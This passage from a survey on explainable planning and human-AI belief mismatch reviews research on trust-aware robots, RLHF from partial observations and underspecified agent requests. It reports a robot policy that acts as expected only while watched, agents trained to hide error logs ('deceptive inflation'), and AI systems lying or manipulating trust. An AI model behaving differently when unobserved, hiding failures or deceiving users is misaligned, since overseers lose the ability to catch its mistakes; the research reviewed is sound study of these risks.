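*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti et al., 2018) tested the idea with people. In one experiment, 22 people played the robot. They had an accurate map and a route, and they marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to show that the route was the best one. Twelve could mark as much as they liked and mostly corrected every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible and mostly produced the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm.

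Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the cost of the route with the alternatives. Others left out facts the teammate could work out by watching the robot, such as that a corridor was clear because the robot had just driven through it.

In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best.

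People asked for explanations less often when the route was the one they expected, but this comparison is based on 13 responses to expected routes and 12 to mixtures. Even for expected routes, they asked about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this to caution, which the scoring encouraged. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation lost 5, so asking raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points.

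The number of facts is only a rough measure of how good an explanation is. A plan may have several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of them more than others, although the theory treats them as equivalent.

### Acting as expected until the user stops watching

Explanations take up the user's attention. In trust-aware planning, the robot earns enough trust to skip some of them. Zahedi and Sreedharan model this as a Markov decision process (MDP) in which each state is a level of trust. In their model, the supervisor watches the robot less as trust grows. An expected plan raises trust by one level. A surprising plan also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching and sees only that the robot reached its goal. If the supervisor is watching when the robot carries out a surprising plan, trust stays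 the same or falls.

In a simulated Mars mission with four levels of trust, the supervisor watches the robot 100, 74, 49 and 24 percent of the time, from the lowest level to the highest. The robot's best policy is to act as expected at the three lower levels and follow its own best plan at the highest. It loses a level whenever the supervisor sees a surprising plan and regains it with one expected plan, so once it has reached the top, it uses surprising plans on 1/1.24, or about 81 percent, of its errands. Starting from the lowest trust, this policy has an expected long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for always acting as expected.

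The version published in 2023 adds an experiment with 79 participants and four kinds of robot. One followed the trust-aware policy, one always acted as expected, one always followed its own best plan, and one chose randomly between those last two behaviours. In each of ten rounds, people could watch the robot or label images for extra points. If they labelled images and the robot failed, they lost points.

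By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always followed its best plan. Trust in the robot that always acted as expected rose fastest, but the difference between it and the trust-aware robot was not statistically significant. The trust-aware robot required less combined robot effort and human watching time than the robot that always acted as expected.

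From the three groups without the trust-aware robot, the researchers also estimated that people watched 72 percent of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23 percent at the highest. Suppose a robot has misread its goal and makes the same mistake on every errand, and the user notices it whenever they watch. The chance that the mistake goes unnoticed for three errands is 0.28³, or 2 percent, at the lowest level of trust and 0.77³, or 46 percent, at the highest.

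The experiment couldn't measure this danger, because both of the robot's plans reached the goal in every task. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, since they had seen too little of the robot, but these people were the most exposed to a mistake. The paper's statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 people remained.

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest making the robot less certain of its own model and giving it a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching. In the contract example, where the user watches one errand in ten, the surprising plan takes 7 units on average and the expected one takes 9. Suppose the surprising plan also has a 2 percent chance of doing 200 units of damage that a watching user would have prevented. This adds 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6 units, for a total of 10.6, so the robot returns to the expected plan. But acting as expected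 also builds trust, so this change alone won't get the user to watch more. The robot would also have to tell the user that it is unsure. Zahedi's later dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), therefore aims for a suitable level of trust and warns against too much.

### Scouts that explain themselves while they learn

The rescue robot knows its goal and explains facts about the building. But *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that have to explain themselves while they learn what their user cares about. Three simulated scouts cross an unknown map to reach a destination. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources. Only the user knows how much each of these four goals matters, expressed as percentages that add up to 100.

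In each round of the game, every scout proposes a move and the user accepts or rejects it. If the user accepts a trip to a suspicious device, the scouts give more weight to investigating devices. They also assume that the user is trying to teach them, so they look for priorities that would make the user's combination of three yes-or-no answers more instructive than the other seven possible combinations.

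The 135 participants formed three equal groups. One saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason for each, such as the time a route would save. The third saw a fuller explanation, including what the scout would give up and how its estimate of the user's priorities had changed. The scouts learned and chose their moves the same way in all three groups, so any difference in what the scouts learned had to come from people's answers.

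Yuan and colleagues scored the scouts' ranking of the user's priorities with a correlation that is 1 for the same order and about 0 for an unrelated one. It reached 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with short explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If there were no ties, those figures would mean the scouts ordered 60, 70 and 75 percent of the pairs of goals correctly. The difference between short and full explanations was not significant. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game.

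Participants also estimated what the scouts were trying to achieve. Those with full explanations did best, while those who saw only proposals got no better as the game went on. Users may therefore be unable to tell that a robot has misunderstood them just by watching it. Explanations did not significantly affect trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

The researchers removed 13 people as statistical outliers, which may have made the groups look more consistent than they were. They also gave every participant the priorities, so the experiment shows that explanations help people convey wishes they already know they have, but not whether explanations remind people of wishes they have left out.

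### Finding the difference from a question

A language model can sometimes find a mismatch without a full model of the user. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The process starts when the user asks why the robot can't do something.

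Suppose the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The language model matches those words to "green mug" in the robot's list of known objects. It then checks whether the robot can in fact perform the action, whether it has located such a mug, and whether a precondition is missing. The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system updates the robot's record.

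The researchers tested the system on 40 simulated exchanges, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79 percent of the cases with a missing precondition. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, the kitchen cabinet had the name of an IKEA product, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92 percent. The same language model did considerably worse when it had only a picture and the question.

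One of the researchers and that same language model graded the answers, and no users took part. The model was small and dated from 2025, so its errors are weak evidence of what current models would do.

Because the system waits for a question, it can't help an owner who doesn't know that the balcony door will stay open. And if the user insists on something false, such as that a closed microwave is open, the robot may adopt the false belief and act on it.

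### Using a false belief instead of correcting it

A robot that can work out which facts will change a user's mind can also work out which falsehoods will. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that a cooperative robot may deceive its user for some greater good, even without malice or a misspecified objective. In an earlier version (2018), they add that the danger is greatest when the robot's values differ from the user's, or when one side has much more knowledge or computing power.

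The formula for balancing cost and explanation could favour a lie. Suppose the commander would accept the robot's best route after hearing either three true facts or one false report of a gas leak on every other route. The lie is shorter, so it has the lower total. The published algorithm can't choose it, because every correction moves the user's model towards the robot's own, but a designer could easily remove that restriction. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) notes that a personal assistant could use the same mathematics to tell white lies that make its user eat more healthily.

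Requiring every statement to be true isn't enough either. When the robot clears the rubble, it tells the commander only that the expected passage is blocked. That is true, but the corridor looks like the best route only because the commander doesn't know about the new opening. The commander may send rescuers through the corridor too. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal explanation can be a lie by omission when it relies on a user's false beliefs, although they reserve the word "lie" for statements the agent knows to be false.

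One partial remedy is an explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later. The 2017 work on model reconciliation already included such explanations. They can be longer than the shortest sufficient explanation, but a later fact won't make an earlier plan look wrong. They still don't tell users everything that matters for their own decisions.

Other replies concern when people would accept deception. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor, who may be tempted to withhold something for a patient's good. The comparison suits a health assistant better than a rescue robot, because the commander is supposed to be in charge of the robot. In *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019), Kambhampati asks under what conditions people would let AI systems tell them white lies.

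Stine Johansen, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a survey of 498 people about robots that lie about the world, hide an ability or pretend to have one. Respondents recognised all three as deceptive but approved of some lies and disapproved of others. Their approval wouldn't be enough to justify lying to a supervisor who needs accurate information to catch the robot's mistakes.

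In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo (2021) found that under one model of how people respond to a robot, the robot's best policy was to deliberately manipulate their trust.

### A corrected belief can change the request

If the owner of the balcony learns that the robot can lift the fern, they may ask it to move the fern out of the sun, a wish the robot could not have inferred through goal alignment. Similarly, the commander may ask for a photograph of the room behind the wall after hearing about the opening. A robot that corrects a user's belief should therefore let the user revise the request before it carries on.

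The robot also has to remember what the user believed when they made each request. If the user learns that the balcony door stays open and then suggests a plan that leaves it open, the robot can no longer infer from that plan that they expect the door to be shut.

The user's questions can also change the task. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user who asks why the robot didn't do something else adds a constraint to the planning problem. For example, the commander might ask why the robot didn't avoid the stairs, and then decide that it should.

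The robot's goal may be the part that needs correcting. If that goal doesn't mention a signature, model reconciliation could lead the robot to explain that any copy of the contract will do. The user would then understand the robot's plan, but the plan would still be wrong. The explanation helps only if the user can reply that the copy must be signed and the robot then changes its goal.

Minimal explanations are also poorly suited to prompting new requests, because the robot chooses facts that justify its plan rather than facts that might change what the user wants. For example, a robot that waters the plants and pushes the balcony door shut may have to explain that the door doesn't shut by itself, but it has no reason to mention that it can lift the fern, even if knowing this would lead the user to ask for the fern to be moved.

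## People who misjudge what a system did or can do

The owner in the cellar gave the robot unsuitable rewards because they had confused two switches. Even a user who has stated the goal correctly may give a system misleading feedback if they misjudge what it did, or give it the wrong tasks if they misjudge what it can do.

### Rating what seems to have happened

Many developers train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then finds a reward function that fits their choices, and the system learns to maximise it. The usual version assumes that people know what the system did, which isn't always true. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only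 in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a person who sees only part of what happens, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. Let G(s) be the true value to that person of a course of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability they give to s after observing o. The apparent value of the observation is then

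A(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

The person prefers observation o to o′ with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (A(o) − A(o′))))

As before, β measures how reliably the person chooses what they think is better.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation fails half the time, and a hidden failure does more damage than a visible one because the user discovers it later. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 75 percent chance the agent never tried to install the software and a 25 percent chance it hid a failure.

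| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | success | 10 | 10 |
| It fails and the agent shows the error | an error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | nothing | −8 | −2 |
| The agent never tries | nothing | 0 | −2 |

An agent that shows errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 points on average. One that hides them is worth 1 but appears to be worth 4. With β = 1, the person prefers the empty log to the error message 88 percent of the time, so a system trained on these choices learns to hide errors. It would learn to show them if the person thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time.

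Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a system scoring better by making people overestimate it. Underestimation can lead to *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to correct people's view of it. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message and is worth 10, but is worth only 7 if it produces a long log that the user has to read. A user who thinks silence means success only 60 percent of the time values silence at 6, so the system learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues prove that when each course of events always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

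The person with the empty log may reason well and still misjudge what the agent did because they have a wrong idea of how it behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the world works would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything.

### Working back from the person's beliefs

A learning program that knows what the person believes can interpret the feedback differently. Let h be the value of a hidden failure and k the value of not trying. The person's choices show that an empty log has an apparent value of −2, so the program knows that

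0.25h + 0.75k = −2

If the person has also judged a log indicating that the agent never tried, the program can infer that k = 0, use that to calculate that h = −8, and train the agent to show its errors.

Without that extra judgement, h and k could both be −2. A hidden failure would then be better than a visible one, which is worth −4, so the agent might still learn to hide errors even though the program has the person's beliefs exactly right. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves undetermined. Apart from a constant, the feedback cannot distinguish two accounts of what the person values if the difference between them, averaged using the person's beliefs, is zero for every possible observation. Here the two accounts differ by 6 for h and −2 for k, so the average difference is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.

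The researchers tested four versions of their software examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard learning failed in all four, while learning that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. In one of the three, the theory had predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also describe a case where some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than the standard method. Even with a correct model of the person's beliefs, a program therefore still needs a safe way to choose among the values that fit the feedback.

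People don't form probabilities for whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré use a simpler description. A person cares about some features of behaviour and gives each one a weight. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. The person's rating is the same sum, but with the strengths they *believe* are present. In one example, a child rates four stories.

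| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The child's ratings of stories 2 and 4 show that non-linear storytelling has a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. Given those weights, the ratings of stories 1 and 3 show that rule-breaking has a weight of −2 and scariness a weight of 1. These four ratings are enough to predict what the child would think of any story, provided nothing else matters to the child.

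The method can also cope with some mistakes. Suppose a programmer values working code at 3 and a security flaw at −5. They miss the flaw in one piece of working code and rate it 3, but spot a flaw in another and rate it −2. If the program's model of the programmer includes the missed flaw, it can work out the weight of −5. If the model assumes they noticed both flaws, the best fit to the two ratings is a weight of −2.5, half the true dislike. If the programmer never notices a flaw in any of the examples, their ratings contain no information about flaws, just as Alice's reward function contained none about lava, and a reward function that favours flaws would fit equally well.

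Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features the person believes they saw, added together in suitable amounts, can reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour. They also prove that the program doesn't need an exact model of the person's beliefs and can use a broader one that *covers* it, meaning that the broader model can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact model allows. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, but if it leaves none, the program recovers the true values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. This is still only a proposal, and the result helps only if the broader model covers the person's beliefs.

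### From a few answers to everything else

People also decide what to delegate to a system based on what they believe it can do. They can't test a language model on every task, so they try a few questions and generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which this makes a better model less accurate in use. One model can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly gives the weaker model only arithmetic, but assumes the stronger one can do all three and so gives it single-variable problems that it gets wrong.

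With ten questions of each kind, the weaker model answers ten and gets them all right. The stronger one answers 30 and gets 20 right, so its accuracy is lower but it gives twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains the user one point, the user is worse off with the stronger model only when a wrong answer loses the user more than one point.

To study how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. People usually kept their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. BERT, a small language model,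 learned to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its predictions imply that people do this more often after seeing a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, as it might for a user who delegates only when 99 percent sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. This small difference suggests that people are slightly more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's, but not that they should prefer Alpaca. All eight models are several generations old.

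People can also misjudge an AI system's preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted an AI system's choices. They overestimated how similar its choices would be to those of people in general and to their own. In the paper's theoretical model, making the system better aligned can harm people who expect it to be like a human, because they then delegate the wrong decisions to it.

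### Explanations that sound right

A user can also judge each answer separately. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people do this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants did not see. They calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

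In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, so someone used to better answers would have seemed overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at spotting which answers were wrong.

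People trusted an explanation less when it began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and found that people there estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer, so the warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

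A model's confidence can help people judge its answers only as far as it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements on realistic factual questions and finds that models' confidence usually ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 70 to 85 percent of pairs. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 percent would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers.

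Asking a model whether it can do a whole task doesn't solve the problem either. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Only some models became less overconfident after failing.

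### An update that makes the team worse

Experience with a system can improve users' beliefs about it. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people used an AI system to translate speech and could ask it to translate again. During the experiment, they got better at asking only when an error mattered. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more mistakes. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

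But users may not get the experience they need. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people's skill grows with practice and declines when they delegate. Suppose a user's skill is 0.7 and an AI system's is 0.6, but the user thinks the system's is 0.8. The user delegates more and practises less, so their skill may eventually fall below the system's.

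What users learn about a system can also go out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how updates to an AI system affect people who have learned when to trust it. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor learns to trust its advice about elderly patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98 percent, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

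The researchers tested the idea with a game in which people and an AI partner called Marvin decided whether objects were defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Players could instead choose a perfect answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent.

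Suppose a player has learned to reject Marvin's answers about blue squares, which make up 20 percent of the objects. The table shows what this player earns by following the same rule after each kind of update.

| Objects Marvin gets wrong | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: all blue squares (20%) | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
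| Compatible update: only small blue squares (15%) | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| Incompatible update: other objects (15%) | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

After the compatible update, the player can raise their earnings to 3.4 cents by learning to trust Marvin on large blue squares. After the incompatible one, they lose almost everything until they learn a new rule. With real players, compatible updates likewise improved the team's results, while incompatible ones made them worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80 percent.

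Players could not judge the objects on their own, because the researchers assigned the right answers at random. A doctor who can question a strange prediction might lose less after an update. The players' results also stabilised again after the disruption, so the total harm depends on how often developers update the system.

Bansal and colleagues measured a *compatibility score*, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right. They trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were all better at telling the two outcomes apart, but their compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 percent. Penalizing new mistakes during training raised the score, at first with little loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore avoid some of this disruption, though high compatibility may reduce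 accuracy.

### When the agent misreads the person

An agent can also be wrong about the person. In the game of staples and paperclips, the human made one of each to show the robot that they valued the two almost equally. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if a robot expects to be taught in this way but the person is just doing the task. They call a person who simply pursues their goal *literal* and one who chooses actions that teach it *pedagogic*. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it expects.

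Suppose a robot sees someone take a paved path and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed, which it initially considers as likely as not. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. Both stay on the path if the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is literal therefore gives "allowed" a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person is actually literal, whereas a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one is just less sure than it could be.

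Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game in which the human and the robot share the same payoff. Let U be that payoff, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

A pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, and a literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A pedagogic human also does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

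They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Some people just did the task, while others knew that a learner would watch them. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot worked out which colours were safe at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of these teachers better than the literal model. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, which was still better than the literal robot's, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

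A model that predicts people's behavior better can be worse at inferring what they want. In Milli and Dragan's example, a person has one of two goals, A or B, and gives one of three signals. One signal comes only from A, another only from B, and the third from either. In a set of nine observations, the third signal came once from A and twice from B. One model predicts the nine signals four times as well as the other, but treats the ambiguous signal as equally likely under both goals. The other model overestimates how often B produces that signal, but correctly makes it twice as likely under B as under A. The better predictor gives the true goals a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, while the other model gives them (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148. The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but it should be 2 because only two of the ambiguous signals came from B.

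How much damage a slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour does depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the damage can be severe. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person behaves oddly at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely in practice.

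Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how much the person's actual choices differ from the robot's model of them, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number c is larger when people's choices depend more sharply on their reward. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Many common biases satisfy this, including some false beliefs about how the world works, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't. The limit applies to the squared error, so making D a hundred times smaller makes the limit on the error itself only ten times smaller.

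*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a person is irrational with robots that wrongly assume the person is roughly rational. That mistake did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one further away. A robot that thinks they considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better.

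### What this means for methods that need the user's model

In the software example, the program can tolerate some error about the person's beliefs. Suppose it has the correct value of 0 for not trying, but puts the person's suspicion of a hidden failure at 30 percent instead of the correct 25. It then calculates that a hidden failure is worth −2/0.3 = −6.7 instead of −8. That is still worse than a visible failure at −4, so the agent learns to show errors. If the program puts the suspicion at 60 percent, it calculates −3.3, and the agent learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the person's beliefs cause only small errors about what they value. But even a small error can change the agent's behaviour when two options are nearly equal.

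Goal alignment, explicable planning and model reconciliation have less protection against errors about the user's beliefs, because they describe those beliefs with fluents that are either true or false. As in the balcony door example, one wrong fluent can keep a robot from asking a question it needs to ask. An explicable robot may take a longer route to match an expectation that nobody has, and a robot that explains its plan may leave out the fact the user needed.

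A robot that isn't sure what its owner believes could keep several candidate models of those beliefs, as the tourist's agent did, and ask about the points where the models differ. Shutting the balcony door as a precaution might be wrong, because an owner who knows it stays open may want fresh air.

The robot also has to update these models because users learn. The players who worked out Marvin's weaknesses held different beliefs after 75 rounds than at the start. Researchers should test how often such models lead the robot to the right goal, because a model can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want, as Milli and Dragan's nine signals show.

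## Language-model agents given incomplete requests

A user with several unpaid requests for money in a payment app tells an AI agent to "handle" them, and the agent pays the overdue ones. The user may have wanted that, or they may have wanted to decline the requests or just hear what they were. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses a similar case to explain *underspecified* requests, which are those whose wording and context together leave more than one course of action open.

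According to She and colleagues, underspecification comes from missing context, whereas ambiguity belongs to the language itself. For example, "Handle my requests" is underspecified on its own, but it would be clear if the user had told the agent the day before to pay anything under $20 and decline the rest. A language-model agent's context is mostly text: the conversation, the descriptions of its tools and the results of its earlier actions. The tools are programs it can call, for example to send an email or transfer money.

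### Ask, assume or carry on

The agent can respond to an incomplete request in three ways. It can ask the user what they want. It can say what it assumes and go ahead, for example by announcing that it will pay everything overdue. Or it can go ahead without noticing that anything is missing.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question in the same way as the question about lava:

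value of a question = best expected result after the answer − best expected result now

The first term is an average over the answers the user might give. In the paper's example, a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

Suppose the right wood is worth 6 points to the user and the right breakfast is worth 1 point. The assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want any of three woods and either of two breakfasts. Each question the user answers subtracts 1 point.

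| Question | Expected points if the assistant guesses | Points if it asks | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which wood? | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Which food? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The assistant should ask about the wood and guess the food. But if it knew that 95 percent of the shop's tables were oak, asking about the wood would be worth only 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points, so it should guess the wood too.

Stating an assumption can be better than asking a question when mistakes are easy to correct, but it helps only if the user reads it. Suppose the assistant draws an oak table and mentions that it assumed oak. It is wrong two times out of three, and the user then has to request a new picture. Asking first loses the user 1 point. If waiting for a new picture loses 3 points, assuming oak loses 2 on average, so the assistant should ask. If waiting loses only 1 point, assuming oak loses 0.67 on average and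 is the better choice. A payment to the wrong person may be impossible to reverse, so an agent should ask about payments even when it is fairly sure.

### Two people sharing a pair of earphones

Sometimes the agent can find the missing information in its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agents could not ask questions, but they could inspect apps and settings. One language model simulated the phone by following a written description of what each action does, and another checked whether the agent had met every requirement.

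In one task, the user is playing a podcast through their own earphones and asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two can listen with one earphone each. The phone plays stereo sound, so each earphone gets only one channel, and the volume balance is set far to the right. If the agent just connects the AirPods, the person with the left one will hear very little.

The agent passes if it meets four conditions:

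- The phone has paired with the colleague's earphones and is connected to them.
- Mono audio is on, so that both earphones play the full sound.
- The balance is close to the centre.
- The podcast is playing through the colleague's earphones.

The last condition is easy to fail because switching to mono pauses the podcast. In a sample run, the agent paired and connected the earphones, read the audio settings, turned on mono, centred the balance and restarted the podcast. The user had mentioned none of these settings. They may have assumed that any earphone plays the whole podcast, much as the balcony owner assumed that the door would shut.

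The four conditions may still omit something the user wants. Some people shift the balance because they hear better with one ear. The phone keeps the new settings when it connects to another device, so this user's own earphones would later play with the wrong balance. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that agents often fail to check whether a change should be temporary, but an agent can pass this task without restoring the old balance.

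The other tasks cover several kinds of unstated requirement. An agent that silences a phone during a medical appointment may need to let emergency contacts through. One that deletes old documents should check for backups first, and one that forwards an email thread to a supplier should remove internal comments about prices. The table shows results for eight of the 16 models.

| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met |
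|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 did much better than the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Letting models reason for longer raised the pass rate by 1.5 points at most. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without looking for relevant information, or turned on a feature without the other settings it needed.

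These pass rates don't show how often agents fail at everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it. They also had a program revise draft tasks until the model attempting them failed. Choosing tasks this way lowers the scores and may affect some models more than others. The results date from February 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the 48.3 percent figure is a poor guide to how the best current agents perform.

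### A research question with a piece missing

A *deep research agent* runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. A user may learn only after reading the whole report that the agent misunderstood the question.

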